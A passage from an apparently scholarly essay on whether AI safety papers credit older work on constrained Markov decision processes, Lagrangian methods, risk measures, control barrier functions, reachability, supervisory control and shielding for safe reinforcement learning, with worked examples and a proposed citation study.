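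The paper does not cite Altman's book or mention constrained MDPs. The gap is notable because a limit on expected harm is an obvious way to formalise safe exploration, and the theory had been available in book form for 17 years. But Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration probably the most studied of their five problems, and they decline to review it at length because two surveys from 2014 and 2015 already had. They could have learned about constrained MDPs from either survey without citing Altman, so the omission does not show whether they knew the theory.

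Weld and Etzioni's paper is cited near the end, in a paragraph on other calls for safety research, but not in the section on side effects. A reader of that section alone would not learn that planning researchers had already worked on the problem.

Some later agendas give the older fields a more prominent place. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, cites research on provably safe controllers and an introduction to neural-network verification. It also cites a 1987 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider on recognising two basic kinds of specification, "safety" (nothing bad ever happens) and "liveness" (something good eventually happens). *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists formal verification and control theory among its research directions. It describes control theory as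 a way to ensure stability, robustness and safety in systems that interact with changing physical surroundings.

These two agendas show that some AI safety researchers know of the older fields, but they are weak evidence about ordinary papers. A proposal for mathematical guarantees would almost have to cite verification research, and listing a topic as a priority does not require anyone to read the theory before starting a project.

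### What a reference can and cannot prove

Authors leave out a relevant paper for several reasons. Wahle and colleagues distinguish deliberate omission, forgetting, and never having known about the work, and all three look the same in a reference list. Sometimes the author cites a survey instead, as "Concrete Problems" does for safe exploration, or treats the idea as common knowledge. Page limits also made older papers from other fields easy to cut. According to Singh and colleagues, the main language-processing conferences long held papers to a strict eight pages, and the first to allow an extra page for references did so in 2008.

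In large studies, a reference that seems to be missing from a paper may be missing only from the database. Nguyen and Eger checked a sample of Semantic Scholar's reference lists by hand and found that some entries were absent and others belonged to different papers. These errors seemed more common for older publications, which makes it harder to tell from the data whether researchers cite old work.

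References that are present can also mislead. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites the study of safety and ethics conferences for evidence on "citation patterns" and reports high "citation homophily", meaning that each community mostly cites itself. But the study measured co-authorship, on the grounds that citations are a noisy and imperfect sign of intellectual influence. "Concrete Problems" cites two papers by the economist Lars Peter Hansen for a statistical technique from econometrics, along with a chapter called "Networks and economic life" from a handbook of economic sociology. The chapter was almost certainly cited by mistake in place of some other work, yet a database would record it as a link from AI safety to sociology.

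A paper can also mention earlier work often without using it. Semantic Scholar marks some references as "highly influential", based mainly on how many times the citing paper mentions them. "Concrete Problems" mentions the two reachability papers in four passages, but it never computes a reachable set or applies a theorem about one. Someone has to read those passages to tell whether they apply the earlier work or only draw a comparison with it.

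### A study that would measure the gap

A direct test could start with a random sample of AI safety papers on problems that the older fields also studied, such as safe exploration or the verification of learned systems. The sample would need to include company reports and forum posts, with links counted as references, because much AI safety work appears there. The researchers should also record whether each paper's authors trained in control, planning or verification. They could then report results separately for AI safety in the broad sense and for the narrower community, so that the answer doesn't depend on which definition they choose.

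Anyone counting these citations would then have to assign each cited work to a field. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* does this by conference or journal, but only when the outlet clearly belongs to one area. It leaves out the AAAI conference, which covers all of AI. Applied to "Concrete Problems", this rule would miss Weld and Etzioni's paper, which appeared at AAAI, and the book on H-infinity control, which has no conference or journal. It would also miss Altman's textbook in any paper that did cite it. Books and papers from general conferences therefore need to be labelled by hand.

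Without a baseline, we couldn't tell whether a 3 percent share of safety papers' references going to the older fields was high or low. The 2026 study shows that random choice is too crude a baseline. A better one would be machine-learning papers from the same year, on similar tasks and with reference lists of similar length, whose authors had no particular interest in safety. A second comparison, with papers on the same problems by control engineers or planning researchers, would show how much of the older literature specialists consider worth citing.

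Even a good baseline can't show whether a particular paper should have cited a particular result. Singh and colleagues, who define citational amnesia as failing to cite "enough relevant good work from the past", acknowledge that nobody can measure it directly, because "enough", "relevant" and "good" all call for expert judgement. So for part of the sample, one specialist from AI safety and one from an older field would read each paper with its references and citations hidden. They would decide whether a matching earlier result existed and was reasonably easy to find, and only then check whether the paper cited and used it. There is some evidence that people can agree on judgements of this general sort, since three annotators who checked 300 links for Muntakim and colleagues were unanimous on 75 percent, but deciding whether an old theorem applies to a new problem is harder than labelling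 a link.

Suppose the specialists found a relevant older result for 120 of 300 safety papers, and 90 of those 120 papers credited it. The crediting rate would be 75 percent, and the other 30 papers would be possible duplicates or restatements. If the rate for the machine-learning comparison group were also near 75 percent, AI safety would be no worse than the rest of machine learning at crediting older work. A comparison rate of 95 percent would support the complaint that AI safety has a particular problem.

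## Limits on cost instead of penalties in the reward

Constrained planning is an easy place to start looking for older results because Altman's 1999 textbook collects many of them. A warehouse manager who wants low running costs could put a price on each empty shelf and minimise the total bill, but she may not know what price to set. It is often easier to say that shelves may be empty at most one day in fifty. In a *constrained MDP*, the planner maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within limits like this.

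### Why no fixed penalty gives the best policy

Suppose the delivery robot repeatedly faces the same choice. Action A is a shortcut through a crowded lobby, with reward 10 and cost 1. Action B is the service corridor, with reward 4 and cost 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.3, so the robot can take A on at most 30 percent of trips. Because A has the higher reward, the best policy takes it exactly that often, for an average reward of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 per trip.

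A designer might instead subtract a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost and have the robot maximise what remains. Then A is worth 10 − λ and B is worth 4. With any penalty below 6, the robot always takes A, and its average cost is 1, more than three times the limit. With any penalty above 6, it always takes B and earns 4. At exactly 6, the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture scores equally well and the robot has no reason to take A 30 percent of the time.

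### Planning by how often things happen

By 1960 Alan Manne and others had shown how to solve an ordinary MDP as a *linear program*, a problem in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. In 1965 Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein pointed out in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* that linear programming can also handle many side constraints, which are awkward for dynamic programming, Bellman's method of working backwards from the last step. Derman's 1970 textbook devoted a chapter to constrained problems.

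The unknowns in the linear program describe how often each state and action occur together. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps on which the robot is in state s and takes action a. Researchers call the whole table of shares the *occupation measure*. With r for reward, c for cost, d for the limit and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving from s to s′, the program is

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

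subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′

Σ x(s, a) = 1 and every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The condition containing p requires the robot to enter each state as often as it leaves. Without it, the solution could have the robot handing over parcels all day and never fetching any. Once a solver has found the shares, the policy is to choose action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states that this policy is optimal when the transition probabilities are known and every policy leads to a single group of states that the robot keeps revisiting. Lodewijk Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk dealt with the general case, in which the best policy may have to change over time.

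The lobby problem has only one state, so the program reduces to maximising 10x(A) + 4x(B) with x(A) + x(B) = 1 and x(A) ≤ 0.3, which gives 5.8 again. A second limit, say on battery use, would add one line. A robot with 323,200 states and five actions needs about 1.6 million unknowns, which is large but manageable. A robot that sees through a camera has too many states for anyone to write down the table.

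### Putting a price on cost

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, reached the same answer by a different method. They had in mind computer and communication networks, where an operator might want an absolute limit on how often the system crashes. They replaced the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost and λ is a *Lagrange multiplier* that sets how much the cost counts against the reward, and solved an ordinary MDP for each value of λ. They proved that as λ increases, neither the cost nor the reward of the best policy can go up. A planner can therefore start with λ at zero and raise it until the cost comes down to the limit.

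Sometimes the cost jumps past the limit, as it does in the lobby at a price of 6. Beutler and Ross showed that two deterministic policies are then equally good at that price, one that exceeds the limit and one that stays below it. The best policy chooses between them at every step by tossing a biased coin. With several states, finding the right bias takes some care. Each toss also affects where the robot goes next, so a fair coin may not give a cost halfway between those of the two policies.

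In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross reported that the planner needs the coin in at most one state. Ross extended this to K limits in 1989 in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, showing that the planner never has to randomise in more than K states. He also showed that a fixed schedule can replace the coin when there is only one limit. In the lobby, the robot could take A on three trips out of every ten.

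The price λ also gives a way to check whether a policy is optimal. For any λ, no permitted policy can earn more than max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.3λ. This bound is 6.5 at a price of 5 and 7 at a price of 10. At a price of 6 it is 5.8, which is what the 30 percent policy earns, so that policy is optimal. When the lowest bound equals the reward of the best permitted policy, as it does here, there is no duality gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is also no gap for certain problems with infinitely many states. His textbook, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, presents the linear program and the Lagrangian approach together.

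All of this theory assumes a known model. In 2005 the control theorist Vivek Borkar published an algorithm that learns from experience instead. It improves the policy quickly and adjusts the weight on cost slowly, raising it when the observed cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, replaced the table with a formula whose adjustable parameters also cover states the learner has not visited, and allowed several limits at once. By 2010, the older literature contained the formulation with limits on cost, an exact solution for small problems and a learning method for larger ones.

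### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied cost limits to neural network policies. The method, known as CPO, begins each round of training with a batch of trial runs, which it uses to estimate how small changes to the network's weights would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost under the limit and the new policy within a set distance δ of the old one. If no such change exists, it makes a change aimed only at lowering the cost.

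CPO works out the price on cost afresh in every round. A Lagrangian method carries the price over from one round to the next and adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

Here J is the measured cost, d the limit and α a step size. Such a method may break the limit many times before the price settles. Achiam and colleagues wanted the limit to hold throughout training, since a real robot can hurt someone while it is still learning. They proved that after an exact update the expected cost is at most

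d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old.

This guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 whatever the robot does, so the guarantee adds no information in this case. A smaller δ tightens the bound but slows learning. The evidence that CPO works in practice therefore comes from its experiments.

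Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. One task rewarded running in a wide circle but limited the time spent outside a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, the robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every experiment. The Lagrangian method usually settled near the limit eventually, but often overshot or overcorrected first. In most of the tasks, both methods added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which gave them a safety margin.

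The experiments with fixed penalties gave much the same result as the lobby. When the ant ran in a circle, a penalty of 1 produced a policy that incurred very high costs, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. Part of this may be a failure of training rather than of the penalty itself, because heavy penalties at the start may stop the robot from exploring. Either way, a usable penalty may lie somewhere between 1 and 5, and a designer could find it only through repeated training runs.

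"Constrained Policy Optimization" cites only some of the earlier work. Achiam and colleagues cite Altman's book for the framework and state that linear programming solves small problems with known models. They do not cite Derman, Kallenberg, or Beutler and Ross, but citing a textbook instead is reasonable. Omitting Borkar and Bhatnagar is harder to excuse, because both had trained policies from experience under cost limits. The paper does discuss a closely related Lagrangian method from 2015 by Yinlam Chow and colleagues.

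This gap does not make CPO a duplicate. Achiam and colleagues say it is the first general-purpose method that nearly satisfies the limit at each iteration, whereas methods of the Borkar type are guaranteed to do so only once learning has converged. However, in the acknowledgements they credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound on policy improvement at about the same time, a simultaneous discovery of the kind Merton studied.

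### Safety Gym and the return of the simple method

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei co-wrote, left out constrained MDPs. Three years later, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended them as the standard way to study safe exploration. They argued that a designer should state what a robot must achieve separately from what it must avoid, and they credited constrained MDPs to Altman from the introduction onwards.

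The paper came with Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments in which a robot moves through clutter to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a safe route. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. They include training cost because accidents during learning also count.

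Their main experimental finding was that simple Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms did better than CPO, although CPO has the more elaborate theory. The announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), describes this as "overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers, so he was correcting his own work. The Lagrangian method was the closest to what Borkar had published 14 years earlier, and engineers have since made it steadier with PID control, a standard tool for correcting errors smoothly.

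The old theory also predicts that these Lagrangian methods can produce the right average cost during training without ever learning a policy that has that average cost. Suppose the robot in the lobby always takes whichever action looks better at the current Lagrange multiplier, and updates the multiplier after each trip. Taking A raises the multiplier by 0.7α and taking B lowers it by 0.3α. For the multiplier to hover around 6, the robot has to take B seven times for every three times it takes A, so the average cost over a long period is 0.3. But the robot never has a policy of taking A 30 percent of the time. If training stops and the engineer freezes the current policy, the robot will either always take A or always take B.

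Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give their own example of this problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy. They conclude that neither fixed weights nor the classical Lagrangian method can be relied on to find that policy. They instead treat the current Lagrange multiplier as part of the state and keep updating it while the robot works. In the lobby, this would produce something very like Ross's rota. Beutler and Ross had dealt with the same difficulty in 1985 by using a coin, though only for problems with a known model and a finite number of states.

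Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the Safety Gym paper as one of two representative papers on unsafe exploration, chosen by citation count. A newcomer who starts with the most cited AI safety work on this problem will therefore soon come across Altman's name.

Ray and colleagues also answer an objection from within AI safety, that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting a system to do what its users intend) from the reward to the cost, because somebody still has to write the cost function and the limit gives no protection against any kind of harm that person leaves out. Ray and colleagues reply that a program could learn costs from human judgements, as other programs had learned rewards. They also expect learned costs to be reusable, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling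 another. In 2019 this was a conjecture, and OpenAI's announcement listed combining constraints with human preferences among its open problems.

### Learned costs for language models

A team at Peking University addressed this problem in 2023 with a method called Safe RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Those judgements normally mix helpfulness with harmlessness, so an annotator who sees a useful answer to a dangerous question has to decide which matters more. The team collected the two judgements separately. They trained a reward model on which of two answers was more helpful, and a cost model on which was more harmful and whether each was safe. The cost model gives answers it classifies as harmful a score above zero, and answers it classifies as safe a score below zero.

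The team then used the Lagrangian method to train Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, to raise the reward while a multiplier rose or fell to hold the average cost under a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. The team sets the problem up as a constrained MDP and cites Altman's book for that framework.

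The update for the Lagrange multiplier is old, but the learned cost model departs from the earlier theory. Altman, like Beutler and Ross, assumes that the cost of each action is given. A learned cost is an estimate, and training pushes the language model towards whatever the estimate misses. Suppose the cost model recognises 80 percent of harmful answers and flags no harmless ones. If it flags 2 percent of all answers, the true rate of harmful answers is 2.5 percent, and that rate will climb if the language model drifts towards kinds of harm that the cost model misses. No theorem about constrained MDPs covers this, because the linear program would treat the mistaken costs as correct.

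Much of the older theory also matters little in this setting. When a language model gives one answer to one prompt, the problem resembles the single choice in the lobby more than a journey through a building, so the conditions that tie each state to the next are no longer needed. Randomising is also easy, because language models normally pick their words at random from a list of likely ones. The theory of sequences becomes relevant again for agents that carry out long tasks.

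In 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues sought firmer guarantees by training language models against a cost limit stricter than the real one, then putting each trained model through a separate statistical test. Their procedure returns a model only if the test shows, with a confidence chosen in advance, that its expected cost is within the real limit. They tried it on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee still applies only to the learned cost, so it does not cover harms that the cost model fails to detect.

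Botong Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, alternated between optimising the language model at a fixed penalty weight and adjusting that weight. They proved that the result is close to optimal, with an error that depends on how flexible the network is. Altman's 1998 theorem addressed the same kind of question, whether the right penalty weight leads to the true optimum. That proof does not directly apply to a network that cannot represent every policy, so the error term is new.

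### Averages and rare disasters

A weakness of limiting expected cost is that the limit doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Suppose the delivery robot may do £10 of damage a day on average. One policy scratches £10 worth of paint every day. Another causes a £100,000 accident one day in 10,000 and does no damage on the other days. Both meet the limit exactly, but few building owners would consider them equally acceptable.

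Safe RLHF has a version of this weakness because of how it scores answers. Safe answers have negative costs, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero even though someone received the harmful answer.

Operations researchers knew about this problem and had several answers. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, limited the variance of the reward and found that the best policy mixes at most two deterministic ones, much as Beutler and Ross had found for average cost. Variance does separate the two robots, because the daily damage from the scratching policy has zero variance, while the standard deviation for the other policy is about £1,000. But unusually good results also increase variance, so a limit on it can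 rule out a policy just because it occasionally does very well.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in 1959. If the owner allows damage above £1,000 on at most 1 percent of days, the accident-prone robot passes, because its accidents happen on only 0.01 percent of days. A stricter limit would rule the robot out, but to set one the owner has to know in advance how rare the disaster is. A chance constraint also doesn't measure how far the cost exceeds the threshold.

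*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of days. For the scratching robot this average is £10. For the other robot it is £1,000, because the £100,000 accident happens on one in a hundred of those worst days. A limit of £100 on this measure would rule out the dangerous policy and allow the harmless one.

Some of these measures still fit the linear program. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) uses the expected shortfall, the average amount by which a result falls below a chosen level. The shortfall at each step depends only on the state and action, so the expected shortfall is a weighted sum of the occupation shares and can go into the program as another condition.

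The probability that a whole day's damage passes a threshold is different, because it depends on how damage adds up along the route. One solution is to add the damage so far to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this for neural policies and handles limits on the average, chance constraints and conditional value at risk in one framework. It cites and builds on earlier work that enlarged the state in the same way for risk-sensitive planning. Tracking damage also makes the problem bigger, and the robot with 323,200 states would have 3,555,200 if it had to remember which of 11 damage levels it had reached.

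Machine-learning researchers knew about these alternatives. Chow and colleagues used both chance constraints and conditional value at risk in their 2015 paper, which Achiam and colleagues cite, and Ray and colleagues describe both as extensions of the basic framework. But in their main experiments, CPO, Safety Gym and Safe RLHF all use the average. The average is easier to estimate, since a learner that sees one disaster in 10,000 runs gets very little information about disasters from a batch of a few hundred. None of these risk measures guarantees that harm will never happen, and limits that must hold at every step require the safe sets of control theory.

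### Which results are new

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO), the Safety Gym paper and Safe RLHF are all credited adaptations of Altman's framework, and none of their main results is a duplicate. CPO applies constrained MDPs to neural networks, and its bound on cost during training is a new result on an old problem, however loose the bound may be. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym combine an old update rule for the Lagrange multiplier with modern learning algorithms. Safe RLHF learns its cost model, whereas the older theory assumed that the cost function was given.

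The argument against fixed penalties comes closest to restating earlier work. Achiam and colleagues present the problem with them as an experimental finding, and OpenAI explains it in its announcement with the example of a self-driving car whose penalty for collisions is too low to matter. Beutler and Ross had already shown when a fixed penalty fails and how randomizing with a biased coin solves the problem. Readers of the two newer accounts learn that penalties are hard to tune, but not that in some problems no amount of tuning will work. The omission is minor, since both accounts recommend the older framework and Altman's book covers the missing theory.

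These papers are a favourable sample, because anyone who writes about constrained reinforcement learning already knows what to search for. A designer who has never heard of constrained MDPs will add a fixed penalty to the reward and tune it by hand, and her paper may never use the word "constraint". If the older work is being neglected, the evidence would be in papers like hers.

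## Blocking actions that lead to unavoidable harm

A limit on average harm still allows an occasional disaster. When even one crash is unacceptable, control engineers and computer scientists compute the safe set, the states from which harm can still be avoided, and block any action that would take the system outside it. Researchers in several traditions developed this idea separately under different names and took years to compare their work. AI safety researchers came to it later, so a fair check of their references has to look for more than one tradition.

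### A car, a wall and a theorem from 1942

Suppose a car driving towards a wall can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20 metres per second. A distance of 30 metres is therefore safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one, so the safe set must be defined over distance and speed together.

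In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a moving system stays inside a set exactly when, at every point on the set's edge, it is moving inwards or along the edge. Control engineers use a version in which at least one available action must meet this condition at each point on the edge (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*).

For the car, let x be the distance to the wall and h = x − v²/10 the distance to spare. If the driver brakes at rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/5. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, and full braking, b = 5, keeps it at zero until the car comes to rest at the wall. With gentler braking h turns negative, and after that no action can prevent the crash. The engineer can therefore check that some available action keeps h from turning negative at the edge, instead of simulating every possible drive.

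Nagumo published his paper in German in a Japanese journal in the middle of the Second World War, and, like Linnainmaa's thesis on reverse-mode differentiation, it was hard to find. Jean-Michel Bony in 1969 and Haïm Brezis in 1970 independently proved closely related theorems, and some authors still call the result the Bony–Brezis theorem.

Real brakes and roads vary. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), a paper on computer-controlled physical systems, allows for a disturbance of limited size. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to 1 metre per second squared, the car may need 50 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 metres per second. The paper's controller also makes decisions only at intervals, so before accelerating it has to check that the car could still stop at the end of the interval. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and the controller is considering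 accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one second, with no disturbance. The car would cover 11 metres, reach 12 metres per second and then need 14.4 metres to stop, so the wall must be more than 25.4 metres away. Fulton and Platzer reject ignoring disturbances that are only 5 percent likely, since on a long drive they may well happen.

### Two ways to find the safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* gives each state a safety value, V, which measures how close the system would come to harm if it did everything possible to keep away. With the wall 30 metres away, V is 20 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second and −10 metres for one travelling at 20. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. No larger safe set is possible, because no sequence of actions can prevent harm from a state where V is negative. The method grew out of the theory of pursuit games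 that Rufus Isaacs developed in the 1950s, and it treats the disturbance as the opponent.

Computing V usually means covering the states with a grid, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. With 100 grid points per quantity, the car and the wall need 10,000 points because they involve two quantities. The race car in Wang and colleagues' tutorial has five (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), so it would need 10 billion.

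A *control barrier function* saves that work if the engineer can guess a suitable function h, positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The controller then limits how fast h may fall, using the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. At the edge this is exactly Nagumo's condition. Away from the edge it makes the car slow down early. With α(h) = h and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared when the wall is 15 metres away, at 4 when it is 12 metres away and at 5 when it is 10 metres away. A simple reachability filter would do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully. The drawback of barrier functions is that nobody has a general recipe for finding h, and a poor choice covers only part of the safe set.

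In the car example, V and h are the same function. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that the exact safety value is always a barrier function for systems that move in discrete steps under bounded disturbances. It credits earlier papers with linking the two methods in continuous time. These links are still recent enough to need explaining. Wang and colleagues complain that methods for certifying safety are scattered across research areas, each with its own terminology, which makes it hard for control engineers to keep track of results in their own field.

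### Removing doomed states

When a system has a finite number of states, a short algorithm finds the safe set. Suppose there are four states, and state 4 is harmful. State 3 leads only to 4, state 2 leads to 1 or 3, and state 1 leads to itself or to 2. The algorithm starts with a list of the harmless states, 1, 2 and 3, and repeatedly removes any state whose moves all lead off the list. It first removes state 3, whose only move is to 4. On the next pass, state 2 can still move to 1 and state 1 can stay at 1, so the algorithm stops. The safe set is {1, 2}, and the system must never move from 2 to 3, even though state 3 itself is harmless.

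Control engineers write the same calculation as an equation:

V(s) = min( l(s), max V(s′) )

Here l(s) is 1 for a harmless state and −1 for a harmful one, and the maximum is over the states s′ that the system can move to. Starting with V equal to l and applying the equation repeatedly changes V(3) to −1 and leaves V(1) and V(2) at 1. The starting values matter because the equation also holds if V is −1 everywhere, which would mean that harm is unavoidable from all four states. In 1972, Dimitri Bertsekas published a recursive procedure of this kind for control systems with disturbances.

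Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham applied the idea to factories and other systems that change through separate events. In their *supervisory control*, published in 1987, a supervisor can forbid some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. If the move from 2 to 3 were a breakdown, the algorithm would also have to remove state 2, and the supervisor would forbid the move from 1 to 2. Ramadge and Wonham wanted the supervisor to forbid as little as possible.

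Computer scientists arrived at the same idea through work on programming. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied how to construct a program automatically from a formula in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements such as "the valve never opens twice in a row". This problem, called *reactive synthesis*, is a game against the environment because the program has to satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the program can always win. When the formula only forbids bad events, the winning region is the safe set. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats "control invariant" and "winning region" as two names for the states that remain after the unsafe ones are removed.

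Wonham and John Thistle were already writing in the early 1990s about the relation between supervisory control and Church's problem, the question from the 1950s that started reactive synthesis. But *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) describes two communities that had worked on these problems "largely separately", and sets out a formal connection for the most basic case. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) discusses a later result that lets researchers solve a supervisory control problem by reactive synthesis, and vice versa.

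The two theories do differ. A supervisor lets the system choose among the permitted events, while a synthesised program normally picks one response. Supervisory control also starts from an explicit model of the machine. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) modelled two examples with a tool from each field and found that the technicalities differed significantly. But control engineers and computer scientists had the same answer by 1989 to the question of which states make harm unavoidable.

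### Shields for learning agents

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied reactive synthesis to reinforcement learning. A shield requires a specification in temporal logic and a rough finite model of the relevant parts of the environment. A program combines the two into a game and computes the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can guarantee that the specification is met. The learner then proposes an action at each step, and the shield replaces that action only if it could lead out of the winning region.

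One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The learner works out how to save energy, and the shield requires no information about energy use.

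The shielded learners did well in all the experiments. In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. From the first episode, a shielded player in a maze modelled on Pac-Man collected everything without hitting the ghost. Each shield took less than 7 seconds to compute. These were small problems, though, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model, so they give little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong.

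A longer version by Alshiekh and colleagues, posted in 2017, includes an arcade game in which the player steers a submarine. The shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the learner's performance. In one of the grid worlds, an unshielded robot never reached the top score because of heavy penalties for unsafe moves. Similarly, a heavy penalty had stopped the simulated ant in "Constrained Policy Optimization" from earning any reward.

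Both versions cite plenty of work on formal methods. Alshiekh and colleagues say they adopt the idea of a shield from a 2015 paper by Roderick Bloem and others, and they also cite earlier work that combined synthesised controllers with reinforcement learning. Neither version cites Ramadge and Wonham's work on supervisory control or Pnueli and Rosner's 1989 paper. The first omission is more notable because the 2017 version also describes a shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step. Such a shield is very nearly a Ramadge–Wonham supervisor, with a learning agent in place of the factory.

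The shielding paper credits and adapts reactive synthesis but leaves out supervisory control, a parallel tradition that its co-author Rüdiger Ehlers knew well. He was also the first author of a comparison between the two fields, which had appeared online the year before. The shielding paper's readers in machine learning, who had no such background, would not have learned from it that control engineers had had a theory of minimal interference since 1987.

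Other authors made more of these connections. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) cites both Ramadge and Wonham and the 2015 shield paper. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites research on barrier functions. By 2022, readers could follow citations from shielding papers to control theory.

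### What a filter costs the learner

Engineers have long worried that a safety filter interferes with learning. A learner that never experiences the results of unsafe actions may keep proposing them, and the filter may then jerk the system back and forth. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the filter need not reduce performance in the long run.

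Their *perfect filter* is based on the largest safe set. It leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. By the theorem, training with this filter never leaves the safe set, any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary MDP still converges, and the best policy under the filter gets as much reward as the best policy that is safe by itself.

The four states from earlier show why the theorem needs the largest safe set. Suppose staying in state 1 earns 1 point, moving from 1 to 2 earns nothing, moving from 2 back to 1 earns 5, and the fatal move from 2 to 3 earns 100. The filter turns every attempted move to 3 into a move to 1, so the learner earns only 5 points for attempting it. The learner ends up alternating between 1 and 2 for an average of 2.5 points per step, the most any safe policy can earn. With a smaller safe set that excluded state 2, the filter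 would limit the learner to 1 point per step.

Part of this result was already in the 2018 shielding paper, where Alshiekh and colleagues argued that a learner's environment and a shield together form an ordinary MDP, so the usual convergence results carry over. For a finite model, it is a short step from there to a guarantee of optimality, since a filter that permits every safe action can't rule out the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues point out that shielded learning relies on finite models, whereas their theorem also covers continuous states. That extension and the explicit guarantee of optimality make their result new, though it addresses an old problem and partly overlaps with the earlier work.

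The conditions are demanding. The perfect filter has to exist, training has to start inside the safe set, and the probability of harm must be exactly zero. If the delivery robot slides sideways on one wet-floor step in ten, the filter has to plan for a slide on every such step. If pedestrians could do anything, there might be no safe state near them, and the safe set could be empty. Oh and colleagues assume that the safe set is not empty. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, they report no violations during training and final rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered learners.

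### Rules for language-model agents

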